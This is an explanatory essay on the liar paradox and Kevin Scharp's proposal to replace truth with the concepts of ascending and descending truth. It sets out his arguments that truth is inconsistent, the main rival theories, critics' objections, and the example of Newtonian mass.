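# Ascending and descending truth: Kevin Scharp's proposal to replace the concept of truth

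## What is the liar paradox, and why is it hard to solve?

The liar paradox is an ancient puzzle about sentences such as "this sentence is not true". If that sentence is true, it seems not to be true, and if it is not true, it seems to be true. Most philosophers who write about the puzzle look for a false step in the reasoning. The philosopher Kevin Scharp thinks that the concept of truth is itself at fault, because the principles that govern it conflict. He designed two concepts that he considers better, ascending truth and descending truth, and thinks people should use them in its place for certain theoretical purposes.

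Those purposes are narrow. In *Replacing Truth*, a draft of the book that sets out the whole proposal, Scharp (2010) did not ask anyone to stop using the word "true". In most situations the risk of paradox is negligible, and he expected only those who try to explain thought and language to notice a change. They face a problem because a popular kind of theory explains what a sentence means by stating the conditions under which it is true. Such a theory of English has to cover the word "true" and every paradoxical sentence that English speakers can build with it.

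### T-In and T-Out

To call a sentence true, a speaker needs a name for it, and quotation marks supply one. In "'snow is white' is true", the inner quotation names a sentence, and "is true" (the truth predicate) applies to that sentence. Some philosophers hold that truth belongs primarily to what a sentence expresses. Most of the literature on the liar still deals with sentences, mainly because, as Kripke (1975) explained in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, logicians already have a mathematical theory of self-reference for them.

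Two principles seem to govern the predicate:

- **T-In:** If p, then "p" is true. Anyone who accepts a sentence may go on to call it true.
- **T-Out:** If "p" is true, then p. Anyone who calls a sentence true may go on to assert the sentence itself.

Any declarative sentence can stand in for p. For example, if snow is white, then "snow is white" is true, and vice versa. Together the two principles make up the T-schema: "p" is true if and only if p. The labels for the two principles come from a 1987 paper by the logicians Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard.

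Neither principle seems to need an argument. If someone said that snow is white and then added that "snow is white" is not true, listeners would wonder what the addition meant. But it is unusual for a concept to obey both principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) compares truth with knowledge and possibility. Whatever is known is the case, but many things are the case without anyone knowing them, so knowledge obeys a counterpart of T-Out but not of T-In. Possibility obeys a counterpart of T-In but not of T-Out, since whatever is the case is possible, but many possible things are not the case. Truth obeys both principles, and the liar paradox needs both.

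### The contradiction, line by line

Let "L" be a name for the sentence "L is not true". Then "L" and "'L is not true'" name the same sentence, so whatever holds of it under one name holds of it under the other (*substitution*). The remaining steps of the argument use only ordinary logic.

1. Either L is true or L is not true. (*Excluded middle*: for any p, either p or not p.)
2. Suppose that L is true.
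3. Then "L is not true" is true. (*Substitution*, from 2.)
4. So L is not true. (*T-Out*, from 3.)
5. So L is true and L is not true. (*Adjunction*, which joins lines 2 and 4.)
6. Suppose instead that L is not true.
7. Then "L is not true" is true. (*T-In*, from 6.)
8. So L is true. (*Substitution*, from 7.)
9. So L is true and L is not true. (*Adjunction*, from 8 and 6.)
10. Either way, L is true and L is not true. (*Reasoning by cases*, from 1, 5 and 9.)
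11. Therefore the moon is made of cheese. (*Explosion*: from a contradiction, anything follows.)

Line 11 follows in two steps in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Since L is true, either L is true or the moon is made of cheese. But L is also not true, so the moon is made of cheese. The same steps prove any other sentence, so a single contradiction is disastrous for a theory with classical logic.

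The quick repairs mostly fail. One is to deny that every sentence is either true or false. That may help with "this sentence is false", but the derivation above does not use falsity; line 1 needs only "true" and "not true". Dropping line 1 does not suffice either, because the contradiction can be derived without excluded middle. Suppose that L is true. By T-Out, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition, so L is not true. By T-In, it follows that L is also true.

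Curry's paradox, named after Haskell Curry, shows that a similar problem arises without the word "not". Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose that C is true. By T-Out, if C is true, then 0 = 1. Since we supposed that C is true, it follows that 0 = 1. So we have proved that if C is true, then 0 = 1. But this is C itself, so by T-In C is true, and therefore 0 = 1.

### Paradox by accident

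Self-reference is harmless in itself. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. A general ban on self-reference, though a natural reaction to L, would also rule out a good deal of legitimate mathematics, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct self-referential sentences inside arithmetic. A more serious problem with dismissing L as a trick is that many paradoxical sentences have nothing odd about them, as the American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke showed using the politics of his day.

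Suppose Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false," and says nothing else about Watergate. Suppose also that Nixon has made ten assertions about Watergate, five true and five false, and now adds an eleventh, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones is right, at least six of Nixon's eleven assertions are false, so the eleventh must be one of them. But if the eleventh is false, Jones's only statement about Watergate is not true, so Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, at most five of the eleven are false, so the eleventh is true and Jones is right. Together, the two men's statements create a liar paradox, possibly without either man knowing it.

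If Nixon had told one more lie and one fewer truth among the first ten, there would be no paradox. Six of his assertions would be false whatever the status of the eleventh, and Jones would simply be right. The words and their meanings are the same in both cases; only the facts about Nixon differ. Kripke concluded that no "sieve" based on grammar or meaning can separate the bad sentences from the good ones, and that ordinary statements about truth are *risky*. Philosophers now call sentences that are paradoxical only under certain circumstances contingent liars. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a short example: "It is raining, and this sentence is false." This sentence is plainly false on a dry day but paradoxical when it is raining.

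Even experts on paradoxes can miss one, as Bertrand Russell did in a story that Kripke retells. Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and considered Moore's "no" the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore had said was true, the "no" was paradoxical rather than false.

### What the main responses give up

A full response to the liar paradox has to do more than reject a line of the derivation. Scharp says it must also explain how a language with all the ingredients of paradox can work as well as English evidently does, and decide whether people ought to change how they think or talk. The main families of response reject different lines, and each has drawbacks.

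**Hierarchies of languages.** In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski kept classical logic and concluded that no language rich enough to describe its own sentences can contain its own truth predicate. He proposed a series of languages instead. The first has no way to talk about truth, the second has a predicate "true-1" for sentences of the first, the third has "true-2" for sentences of the second, and so on. L never arises, because no predicate in the series applies to sentences that contain it. But this approach gives up the single word "true". Kripke's objection again involves Watergate. If John Dean and Nixon each call everything the other says about Watergate false, each man's "false" would have to sit on a higher level than the other's, which is impossible. Yet if Dean has said even one true thing about Watergate, anybody can see that Nixon's claim is false. Tarski was thinking mainly of formal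 languages. He seems to have regarded the everyday notion of truth as incoherent and in need of a scientific replacement, a view that anticipates Scharp's proposal.

**Neither true nor false.** Kripke's theory has one truth predicate, which leaves some sentences without a value. At the start the predicate applies to nothing. The theorist first sorts sentences that do not mention truth into true and false as usual, then sentences about the truth of those sentences, then sentences about *them*, until a stage adds nothing new. A sentence that gets a value in this way is *grounded*, meaning that its value traces back to sentences that do not mention truth. L never gets a value. Taken as a lesson about logic, the theory gives up excluded middle, at least for liar sentences. It also gives up some things that one would like to assert. A follower of Kripke cannot truly state, in the language of the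 theory, that L is not true, because then L would be true. Some harmless sentences lack a value too. Scharp (2018), in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, observes that "no sentence is both true and false" is ungrounded and gets no value in the simplest version of Kripke's construction.

Graham Priest, a dialetheist, accepts the derivation as far as line 10 but no further. He holds that L is both true and not true, and he rejects explosion. Dialetheists need a separate treatment of Curry's paradox, because it reaches "0 = 1" without passing through a contradiction. Several critics also doubt whether a dialetheist can say that a sentence is *just* true, meaning true and not also false, though this is still disputed.

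**Restrictions on T-In or T-Out.** A philosopher who wants to keep classical logic can drop one of the two principles. If she drops T-In, lines 2 to 5 still hold, so L is not true. But "L is not true" is L itself, so she asserts L while denying that it is true. If she drops T-Out instead, lines 6 to 9 still hold, so she has to call L true while rejecting it. According to Scharp, far more philosophers keep T-Out, since hardly anyone wants to say that the liar sentence is plainly true. But dropping T-In may not be enough. In 1963 the logician Richard Montague proved that T-Out leads to a contradiction even without T-In, given a few attractive assumptions: that the instances of T-Out are themselves true, that the truths of logic and basic arithmetic are true, and that when a conditional and its "if" part are both true, so is its "then" part.

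**Non-classical logics.** The gap and glut views (neither and both) usually come with a logic weaker than the classical one, which lets their defenders keep T-In and T-Out. More radical proposals leave "or" and "not" alone and change how premises combine. The derivation uses line 2 twice, first to reach line 4 and then as half of line 5. Some logicians deny that using a premise twice is always equivalent to using it once. Others deny that arguments can always be chained together, so C may not follow from A even though B follows from A and C follows from B. Mathematicians routinely take both kinds of step without noticing. Scharp also objects that any theory that stays coherent only in a weak logic becomes contradictory again when it is applied to a language with stronger logical resources.

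Other philosophers think that the meaning of "true" shifts with the context, or that the definition of truth is circular and the liar sentence L therefore flips endlessly between true and false. Scharp belongs to a smaller group who think the paradox shows, as it appears to, that the language or the concept of truth is inconsistent.

### Revenge

Many of these responses run into the same kind of trouble when their defenders try to state them in full. One such response holds that liar sentences are neither true nor false. It faces a problem with the sentence R, which says "R is false or neither true nor false". If R is true, then it is false or neither, and so it is not true. If R is false or neither, then what it states is the case, and so it is true. The third status was meant to avoid contradiction, but assigning it to R produces one, just as calling R true or false does.

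This is a *revenge paradox*, in which someone builds a new liar from the concepts or commitments of a proposed solution. A defender of gaps can answer by refusing to say that liar sentences are neither true nor false, but that means giving up the claim that was supposed to be the solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central problem for the approach is that it "cannot accurately state its own solution to the Liar." Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some accept limits on what a language can express, and others add new notions of "determinate" truth, which critics then use to construct further liars. Scharp takes revenge paradoxes very seriously and traces them to a single source, which is that principles people want in a theory of truth are logically equivalent to liar sentences.

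### Scharp's proposal and its history

Scharp calls his project *conceptual engineering*, which means assessing concepts and improving or replacing the defective ones, rather than only describing them. His first degree was in mathematics, and he wrote his dissertation at Pittsburgh under the philosopher Robert Brandom. He went to Ohio State University in 2005, later directed the Arché research centre at St Andrews, and has been a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign since 2023.

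The proposal first appeared in outline in a 2007 paper in the journal *Inquiry*, also titled "Replacing Truth". Scharp says on his website that the paper criticises earlier inconsistency theorists for failing to see that if truth is an inconsistent concept, people should replace it. A companion paper from about the same time, "Aletheic Vengeance" ("aletheic" means "to do with truth"), argued that any theory of truth that keeps certain basic rules of inference is inconsistent, implies that parts of itself are not true, or avoids revenge only by restricting what it covers. In 2011 Scharp published the formal theory of the two new concepts, with a proof that it is consistent if standard set theory is.

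Scharp's book *Replacing Truth* (2013) combined these pieces with a theory of inconsistent concepts and an account of how the ordinary word "true" works. He developed that account in a long *Philosophical Review* article the same year and published another paper on revenge in 2014. Andrew Bacon, Matti Eklund and Patrick Greenough then wrote critical articles on the book for a symposium in *Inquiry*. Scharp's replies, published online in January 2018 and in print in 2019, contain some of his clearest statements of the view and a few concessions.

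In his later papers, Scharp was somewhat less committed to this particular pair of concepts. In a 2021 article, he argued that the platitudes about truth conflict in so many ways that there is no property of being true, only many similar properties that each satisfy some of the platitudes. He still recommended ascending and descending truth, but he thought it more important that philosophers survey the whole range of candidates, any of which might turn out to be among the concepts that replace truth.

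## What is an inconsistent concept, and is truth one?

To explain what an inconsistent concept is, Scharp invented the word "rable" and gave it two rules:

- "Rable" applies to anything that is a table.
- "Rable" disapplies to anything red, meaning that nothing red is a rable.

A brown table is a rable and a red shirt is not. The rules do not cover a blue shirt. They conflict on a red table, which is a rable because it is a table and is not a rable because it is red. Someone who trusts the rules could "prove" that there are no red tables, since any red table would both be and not be a rable.

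The two rules are consistent with each other, and in a world without red tables they would be harmless. But Scharp calls a concept inconsistent if its rules conflict with each other or with the facts, so that some of them are false. Matti Eklund, in *Inconsistency and Replacement*, finds it "a bit jarring" to use the word for a mere conflict with the facts, though he thinks nothing important depends on this choice of word.

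Whether a concept is inconsistent can depend on facts about the world, so people can have an inconsistent concept without suspecting it. Scharp adapts an example from the philosopher Anil Gupta, in which a community has two ways of telling whether one thing is "up above" another. When its members can see both objects at once, they judge by eye. When they cannot, they work out whether the line between the objects is parallel to a fixed direction, "Standard Up". If their country is flat, the two methods agree. If they live on a sphere, the methods conflict everywhere except at the place where Standard Up points straight up, so one object can both be and not be up above another. They would have to learn the shape of their planet to discover this, because they could not work it out just by thinking about what they mean.

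The definition of a newly invented word like "rable" may fail, leaving the word meaningless and no concept to be inconsistent, but this is hard to believe about a word with a long history of use. Scharp's main real example is "mass" in Newton's physics. Physicists reasoned with the word for centuries and understood one another, and Scharp does not think a whole community could discover that one of its established words had never meant anything.

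### Why "round square" is different

"Round square" is a consistent concept, unlike "rable", even though nothing can be both round and square. Scharp calls it *unsatisfiable* instead. Anyone can use it correctly by saying of each thing in the world that it is not a round square. Its rules are that round squares are round and that they are square, and neither implies that any exist. Jamin Asay points out in *Irreplaceable Truth* that the definition of a round square leads to the correct conclusion that there are no round squares, while the rules for "rable" lead to the incorrect conclusion that there are no red tables.

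The word "rable" is inconsistent because its definition has one rule for what the word applies to and another for what it does not apply to, and both rules cover red tables. If Scharp had defined a rable as a table that is not red, a single rule would settle both questions. The word would then be consistent, and a red table would not be a rable.

A speaker cannot avoid inconsistency by refusing to apply "true" to the liar sentence L, as she would refuse to apply "round square" to anything. To say that L is not true is to assert L, so by T-In she would then have to call L true. Scharp concludes that there is no consistent way to use the concept of truth properly, whatever one says about L.

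### What makes a principle constitutive

So far "rules" has meant the principles someone laid down for an invented word. Nobody laid down rules for "true", so Scharp needs a way to tell which principles belong to an ordinary concept and which are just things people believe about it. He calls the principles that belong to a concept *constitutive*.

If some concepts are inconsistent, people can have a concept without believing all its constitutive principles, contrary to a common view. Physicists today, for example, understand Newton's concept of mass but reject some of its principles. Eklund had proposed that people who have a concept are only *disposed* to accept its principles. Scharp objected that someone could lose even this disposition. He imagined Otto, who learns the word "rable", realises that it is inconsistent and trains himself out of any disposition to accept its rules. On Eklund's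 view, Otto has lost the concept, though he seems to understand the word as well as ever.

In the 2010 draft, Scharp's own answer was that having a concept gives people a right to rely on its principles. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, he called this right an *entitlement*. People need no evidence for the principles, but they lose the entitlement if they find a reason for doubt. Otto, for instance, is no longer entitled to rely on both rules for "rable", but he still has the concept because he *would* be entitled to rely on them if he had no evidence against them. Since people can be entitled to believe something false, a constitutive principle can be false.

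Eklund objected that this only moves the question back a step, to what entitles a person to these principles in particular. The draft traces the entitlement to the abilities a person acquires in learning the concept, but Eklund found no thorough account of how abilities produce entitlements. In the 2018 replies, Scharp said he was neutral on the question, though tempted by the idea that people are entitled to such principles because they treat one another as entitled to them.

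Scharp made a larger change in the same replies. He now considered it a mistake to define constitutive principles by what it takes to have a concept, and he started instead from what happens in conversations. People normally take for granted that they mean the same things by their words. But if someone says "not all vixens are vixens", the others will stop and wonder what he means by "vixen". Scharp calls this *meaning reflection*, and a principle is constitutive if denying it sets off meaning reflection. The person who denied it then has to do more than usual before others will credit him with the claim. He has to convince them that he uses the word as they do and has a good reason to say something so odd. Otherwise they will assume he is talking about something else.

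On this account, a principle is constitutive only for particular words. If someone says that cats are complex robots, listeners may wonder what she means by "cat" or "robot", but not what she means by "complex". A principle can also be constitutive for one person and not for another, and it can be more or less constitutive. If someone in the Amazon jungle says that there is a penguin outside, listeners may briefly wonder what he means by "penguin", but a short explanation would settle it. Someone who asserts a contradiction will find it far harder to convince listeners that he means what he says.

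Scharp measures the strength of such reactions on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts a principle as constitutive if its strength is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and for one speaker "all unmarried adult men are bachelors" has a strength of 0.9. If thinking about the Pope lowers it to 0.85, she has revised her concept of a bachelor slightly but still has the same concept. If it falls to 0.7, she has a new concept, because Scharp identifies a concept by its set of constitutive principles.

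### Constitutive or just obvious?

Eklund doubted that the notion explains anything that obviousness does not. "There are trees" is hardly part of the meaning of "tree". Yet if someone rejected it, along with many other obvious truths about trees, Eklund would suspect that she did not mean *tree* by "tree". He would not need a special class of principles to explain his suspicion, because at some point it is more charitable to suppose that she uses the word differently than that she believes so many absurd things. W. V. Quine had similarly questioned what we learn about a sentence when someone calls it *analytic*, meaning true by virtue of its meaning, as well as obvious.

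Scharp replied that a claim can be obvious without being constitutive, and constitutive without being obvious. Evolution may be obvious to a biologist, but when an evangelical Christian denies it, she does not wonder whether he means something else by "dog". Scharp thinks it is not at all obvious that the Earth is roughly a sphere, yet people who hear about the Flat Earth Society wonder what its members mean by "Earth". He added that constitutive principles, unlike obvious claims, can be false.

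The biologist is a good example, but the flat-earthers are a doubtful one, since most people would probably say they mean the same planet as everyone else and are wrong about it. The penguin example is also a problem for Scharp, because "There are no penguins in the Amazon" is surely not part of what "penguin" means, yet denying it can prompt some meaning reflection. Much therefore depends on the threshold, and Scharp's replies include no rule for setting it.

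Eklund had foreseen that Scharp might appeal to degrees and thought this would make the view less interesting. Quine already held that some beliefs are closer to the core of our thinking than others. If constitutive principles are much the same as core beliefs, then calling truth inconsistent only means that some of our core beliefs about truth conflict, which is far less surprising. Scharp answered that constitutivity is a subtler notion than Quine's and that his own theory makes testable predictions. He said in 2018 that testing was under way but gave no results.

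### The case for T-In and T-Out

If someone says that snow is white but denies that "snow is white" is true, his listeners will wonder what he means by "true", but not what he means by "snow". T-In is therefore constitutive for "true" and not for "snow" by Scharp's test. A philosopher might accept "stealing is wrong" but refuse to call it true because he thinks it expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. Scharp allows for such exceptions, but he says that liar sentences do not seem to be among them.

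He also appeals to what the word "true" is for. A mathematician who has forgotten what the modularity theorem says can still endorse it by saying "the modularity theorem is true". This works only if the theorem follows from what she said, which T-Out guarantees, and if those who accept the theorem can call it true, which T-In guarantees.

The most direct argument that truth is inconsistent starts from the premises that T-In and T-Out are both constitutive and that liar sentences exist and have meanings. By ordinary logic, T-In and T-Out then lead to a contradiction, so at least one of them is false, and a concept with a false constitutive principle is inconsistent. Scharp does not have to say which one is false. In the replies he compares the situation to a wormhole, because anyone may assume T-In and T-Out without argument, yet they lead straight to a contradiction, which is about the hardest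 thing to get other people to accept.

This argument treats truth as the source of a contradiction that also depends on logic. Eklund remarks that a more cautious theorist could conclude only that our language as a whole is inconsistent, without singling out the word "true". Scharp agrees that calling truth inconsistent and holding it responsible for the paradox are separate claims, and says he defends them separately. Almost every other response to the liar paradox is designed to block the direct argument, so he needs further arguments, and the 2010 draft adds several.

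### The expressive argument

People use "true" to generalise, as in "a rational person ought to believe only what is true". According to Scharp, if truth is a consistent concept, "true" can do this only if any sentence p is interchangeable with "'p' is true" (outside special contexts such as reports of what someone believes). But a logic that allows this exchange has to avoid Curry's paradox. One way is to give up either *conditional proof*, which lets us prove "if p, then q" by supposing p and deriving q, or *transitivity*, which lets us chain arguments. Scharp thinks we should keep both, so he concludes that truth, which everyone agrees is useful for generalising, must be an inconsistent concept.

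Scharp admits that opponents are most likely to deny that we should keep both rules. They could also give up *contraction*, the rule that using a premise twice is no different from using it once. The draft's version of the argument leaves out this option, but the published book includes contraction, according to a review by the logician David Ripley (2014).

Ripley also thinks that giving up transitivity loses much less than Scharp supposes. Some nontransitive logics accept every classically valid argument, as well as T-In and T-Out for every sentence, and still don't make everything provable. They just don't guarantee that two valid arguments can always be joined into a third. Scharp called this kind of theory "baffling", but Stephen Read, who also reviewed the book, complained that Scharp had not looked closely into why anyone would hold one. The expressive argument shows that keeping a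 consistent concept of truth requires giving up something in logic, but it doesn't show that the loss is too great.

### The meaning argument

The next argument concerns truth-conditional semantics, the kind of theory that explains what sentences mean by stating the conditions under which they are true.

1. If truth is a consistent concept, truth-conditional semantics cannot cover every meaningful sentence.
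2. If truth-conditional semantics cannot cover every meaningful sentence, it is unacceptable.
3. Truth-conditional semantics is acceptable.
4. So truth is an inconsistent concept.

Scharp bases line 1 on past attempts to solve the liar paradox. A semantic theory for a language that contains "true" needs a solution, because otherwise it implies a contradiction. Scharp argues that every solution on which truth is consistent leads to revenge paradoxes, and that defenders of such a solution can avoid them only by refusing to apply it to certain sentences. The semantic theory then doesn't apply to those sentences either. He supports line 3 by citing the success of truth-conditional semantics in linguistics.

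Scharp himself, however, thinks truth is unfit for this kind of semantics. He raised this worry in the draft and answered that he would keep the theory in a new form, with ascending and descending truth replacing truth. Eklund then showed that this answer causes a problem for the argument. As Scharp restates the objection, *strict* truth-conditional semantics uses truth, whereas *rough* truth-conditional semantics uses truth or something like it. On the strict reading, Scharp has to reject line 3, because he thinks the inconsistency of truth makes the strict theory unacceptable. On the rough reading, line 1 is false, because a rough theory can use some other concept and cover every sentence whether or not truth is consistent.

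Scharp wrote "Ouch" in reply, since he had checked the book for this kind of problem and missed this one. He conceded that he does not accept the premises himself, but defended the argument as an internal critique, meant for people who think that truth is consistent or who have no opinion. He believes that these people ought to accept all three premises on the strict reading. Philosophers often argue this way. Intuitionists, for example, reject certain classical proofs by contradiction, but they may still use one against a classical logician, who accepts it.

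The defence is fair, but it weakens the argument, because an internal critique can show people that their beliefs conflict but they can still choose which one to give up. Hartry Field, who developed one of the leading non-classical theories of truth, already rejects truth-conditional theories of meaning, so line 3 will not persuade him. Scharp answers that Field rejects them for purely philosophical reasons, and that philosophers should not overrule a successful science on that basis.

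Others may prefer to reject line 2 and accept a semantic theory that leaves out some odd sentences. Scharp replies that the theory would have to leave out a huge number, since Kripke showed that most ordinary statements about truth could be paradoxical if the facts were unfavourable. He also thinks it is worse for a general theory to make no prediction than to make one that is slightly off, as Newton's mechanics did about the orbit of Mercury. But few of the statements that *could* be paradoxical actually are. A theorist could leave out only those, but often wouldn't know which they are.

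### Is truth the best suspect?

Scharp argues that the inconsistency of the concept of truth best explains why the liar paradox has survived so many attempts to solve it. If the constitutive principles of truth conflict, any theory that satisfies them all will be contradictory, and its author can remove the contradiction only by restricting the theory or by accepting that parts of it are not true. This would explain both the original paradox and the revenge paradoxes that follow it.

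Field blames revenge paradoxes on words other than "true". His theory has an endless series of ever stronger notions of "determinately true". A critic can try to combine them all into one notion and use it to build a revenge paradox. Field replies that the combined notion seems intelligible but ultimately isn't. Scharp objects that defending truth this way means condemning a long list of concepts, including certain kinds of negation, the ordinary conditional, determinateness, groundedness and paradoxicality. He argues that each of them is well behaved in a language that has no word for truth, whereas truth is involved in every one of these paradoxes.

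Scharp argues that banning the suspicious words would not work either. Suppose a language contains none of them but can still describe sentences in other languages. One of its speakers might say, "The first sentence of the most popular book in Springfield's library is not true." If that book is in a language with fewer restrictions, its first sentence could be a revenge sentence, and the speaker would then have imported a paradox without using a banned word.

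The philosopher Michael Glanzberg explains apparent revenge paradoxes differently. He thinks that people can always reflect on a theory of truth they have stated and arrive at a stronger one, and that the apparent paradoxes are just steps in this endless process. Scharp objects that on this view nobody can ever express the unrestricted concept of truth that all of these theories are supposed to describe.

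Ripley accepted the method of looking for what the paradoxes have in common, but applied it to more paradoxes. Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, does not involve truth, and neither does a version of Curry's paradox about valid arguments. Curry's paradox does not need negation, and the liar does not need the conditional. Ripley found that only contraction and transitivity are involved in all of them. Scharp regards both as constitutive of validity, so by his own method he should suspect that validity, rather than truth, is the inconsistent concept.

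This objection is serious because Scharp had investigated only paradoxes that arise for theories of truth, so truth was bound to be involved in all of them. But Ripley acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether his wider collection of paradoxes has a common source. Scharp has also said, in a discussion of paradoxes about knowledge, that he is suspicious of attempts to turn a solution to one paradox into a solution to another, because they "just usually don't work". Scharp's explanation is the simplest one if the liar and its revenge paradoxes form a family of their own, but it is too narrow if they belong with Russell's paradox.

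### Does the diagnosis matter?

Eklund also asked what the claim that truth is an inconsistent concept adds. He imagined a theorist who agrees with Scharp about which sentences are true but has no views about constitutive principles. This theorist avoids revenge paradoxes just as well as Scharp does, so the failure of other solutions is not evidence against her view.

Scharp answered that she could introduce the words "ascending true" and "descending true", but she would only be adding two words that do not cause similar trouble, which would have nothing to do with the liar paradox, since the paradox is about the word "true". Scharp introduces them *because* truth is defective. He thinks this diagnosis also explains why other solutions are so unsatisfying: they change the subject, since a concept without the conflicting principles is no longer the concept of truth.

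Scharp's further reason comes from his theory of the ordinary word "true", which holds that whether the word applies to a sentence can depend on who is assessing it. Linguists usually defend such theories with examples in which two people disagree and neither seems to be wrong, as often happens with matters of taste. Few people would expect such examples for "true". But Scharp thinks this kind of theory is also right for words that express inconsistent concepts, so his case for applying it to "true" depends almost entirely on the diagnosis that truth is an inconsistent concept.

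Eklund could reply that the imaginary theorist does not need inconsistent *concepts*, because she could point out instead that people make inconsistent judgements about what is true. Scharp considered this reply and said that he knew of nobody who had collected the data. He called his own position a "promissory note" until linguists investigate the word, and said he would defer to them if their tests went against him. His answer about replacement, that someone who proposes to replace a concept has to say what is wrong with it, is stronger because it does not depend on future data.

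### Other inconsistency views

Philosophers usually credit a 1979 article by Charles Chihara with the idea that the paradoxes reveal an inconsistency in truth, although Read notes that Chihara himself suggested the idea was Tarski's. Many who have since adopted it disagree about what follows from it.

Eklund thinks that some constitutive principles are false and that our words have whatever meanings come closest to making all the principles true. Several candidates may be equally good, in which case the words' meanings are partly indeterminate. Scharp objects that Eklund still uses the concept of truth to explain what sentences mean, even though Eklund believes the concept is inconsistent.

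Douglas Patterson draws the much more radical conclusion that English sentences are, strictly speaking, meaningless. He argues that people who understand English are guided by a theory of what its sentences mean, and that this theory is inconsistent because English contains the word "true". On his view, people can still communicate because they are all guided by the same inconsistent theory. Scharp replies that no argument for this conclusion could be more convincing than the fact that English is meaningful. He invites readers to imagine a newspaper report that scientists have discovered that French is meaningless.

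Graham Priest agrees that the principles behind the paradox are constitutive of the concepts involved, but he sees no defect in the concept of truth. He thinks that constitutive principles have to be true, so he accepts the contradiction that follows from them. For him, the only thing to correct is the belief that no contradiction is ever true. Scharp disagrees because he finds it easier to believe that a constitutive principle is false than that a contradiction is true. Giving a word a meaning does not make the world fit it, just as defining "rable" would not eliminate red tables.

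Few of those who do find a defect think anyone needs to do something about it. Eklund says he has tended not to be concerned with the question. Alexis Burgess and John Burgess recommend that people keep talking about truth but treat such talk as a kind of fiction. Scharp is unusual in wanting to replace the concept with new ones.

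## Why replace truth, why with two concepts, and what must they do?

Scharp's argument for replacing truth has three steps. The concept is inconsistent, its inconsistency stops it from doing a job people want it to do, and other concepts can do that job without the defect. In *Interview with Kevin Scharp* (Grossi, 2018), Scharp called steps like these "the boxes that you have to check" before replacing a concept.

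Inconsistency alone is not enough reason to replace a concept. "Rable" is inconsistent, but nobody needs a better version of it, because nobody needs to know which things are rables. Some other inconsistent concepts are useful, but their defect does little harm. Gupta's community could go on saying "up above" indefinitely if their country were so small that their two methods never gave noticeably different answers.

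Scharp thinks that truth is useful and that its defect causes problems, above all in truth-conditional semantics. In the 2010 draft, he adds an argument that does not depend on such semantics. The philosopher David Lewis had imagined an interpreter who knows only the physical facts about a stranger, Karl, and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. If Karl is like everyone else, he has a word for "true", he moves freely between a sentence and the claim that it is true, and he can produce liar sentences. Scharp argues that nobody can complete the interpretation, because one that makes T-In and T-Out true of Karl's word and gives his "not" and "if" their ordinary meanings contains a contradiction. He concludes that the paradoxes "threaten the very idea that we are people", at least if being a person involves being interpretable in this way.

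That is an exaggeration, because an interpreter can decide that one of Karl's principles is false, as Scharp does. But she still has to explain what Karl's word applies to. Her own word "true" has the same defect, so she can hardly rely on it and needs new concepts for the explanation.

Deflationists think that truth explains nothing and that "true" is only a handy device for endorsing claims and generalising about them. Scharp says in the published book that deflationists have no reason to replace truth, because they give it no explanatory job. Greenough (2015) disagrees in *Conceptual Marxism and Truth*, arguing that a deflationist could notice that the device breaks down on liar sentences and replace it with two better ones. Greenough seems right, since the three steps apply to any useful job, explanatory or not.

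### Milder remedies

People who discover that one of their concepts is inconsistent can, instead of replacing the concept, reinterpret what they used to say and decide that it was consistent all along. Scharp thinks this is the most common reaction. He expects that as a general policy it would lead to some very strange and uncharitable interpretations, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

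People can also try to contain the damage. Faced with a red table, they would say neither that it is a rable nor that it is not. Several philosophers have recommended this for truth, and people who have just heard of the liar paradox often suggest it too. But to contain the paradoxical sentences, speakers have to recognise them, and Kripke's Watergate example shows that they often cannot. Scharp mainly objects that containment "treats the symptoms instead of the disease". He recommends it only as a temporary measure while people decide what should replace the old concept. Greenough himself prefers a less radical change to the concept of truth.

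Scharp has become less radical. Asay notes that Scharp, in his early papers, wanted to retire the concept of truth, and quotes him as writing that "inconsistent concepts should not be employed". In the 2010 draft, Scharp still introduces replacement as a policy of giving up the old concept. But later in that draft, and in the published book, people keep the word "true" and need the successor concepts only where the difference between ascending and descending truth matters.

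### The example of mass

Scharp's model for this kind of change is Newton's concept of mass, an example he takes from a 1973 paper by Hartry Field. Two principles governed the concept:

- An object's mass is its momentum divided by its velocity.
- An object's mass is the same in every frame of reference, which means that observers agree about it however they are moving.

The two principles are consistent in Newton's physics but conflict in Einstein's special theory of relativity. An object with mass *m* at rest has momentum *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) when it moves at speed *v*, where *c* is the speed of light. Dividing this by the velocity gives *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which increases with speed. Observers who are moving differently measure different speeds for the same object, so they also get different results for its momentum divided by its velocity.

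Relativity therefore has two quantities where Newton had one. *Relativistic mass* is momentum divided by velocity, and it varies from one observer to another. *Proper mass*, also called rest mass, is the same for every observer, but it is not momentum divided by velocity. Each keeps one of Newton's principles and gives up the other. Physicists can also define both in terms of energy. An object's relativistic mass is its total energy divided by *c*², and its proper mass is what remains if we leave out its energy of motion before dividing. (In the 2010 draft, Scharp accidentally swaps these two definitions, though he matches the quantities to Newton's principles correctly.)

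Suppose an object has a mass of 1 kg at rest and flies past at 0.6 times the speed of light. The square root is then √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8, so the object's relativistic mass is 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg. Its proper mass is still 1 kg. If someone asks for "the" mass of the object, Newton's principles support both answers. At 30 metres a second, a typical motorway speed, the two masses differ by only about 5 parts in 10<sup>15</sup>, or five trillionths of a gram for this object, so an engineer who designs cars can ignore the difference and talk about mass.

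Once physicists knew that Newton's concept failed in some situations, they still had to find out which ones. They could do this with relativity, which let them calculate the difference between the two new quantities at any speed. Scharp concludes that people should replace a useful inconsistent concept partly because they need the replacements to determine when they can safely use the old one.

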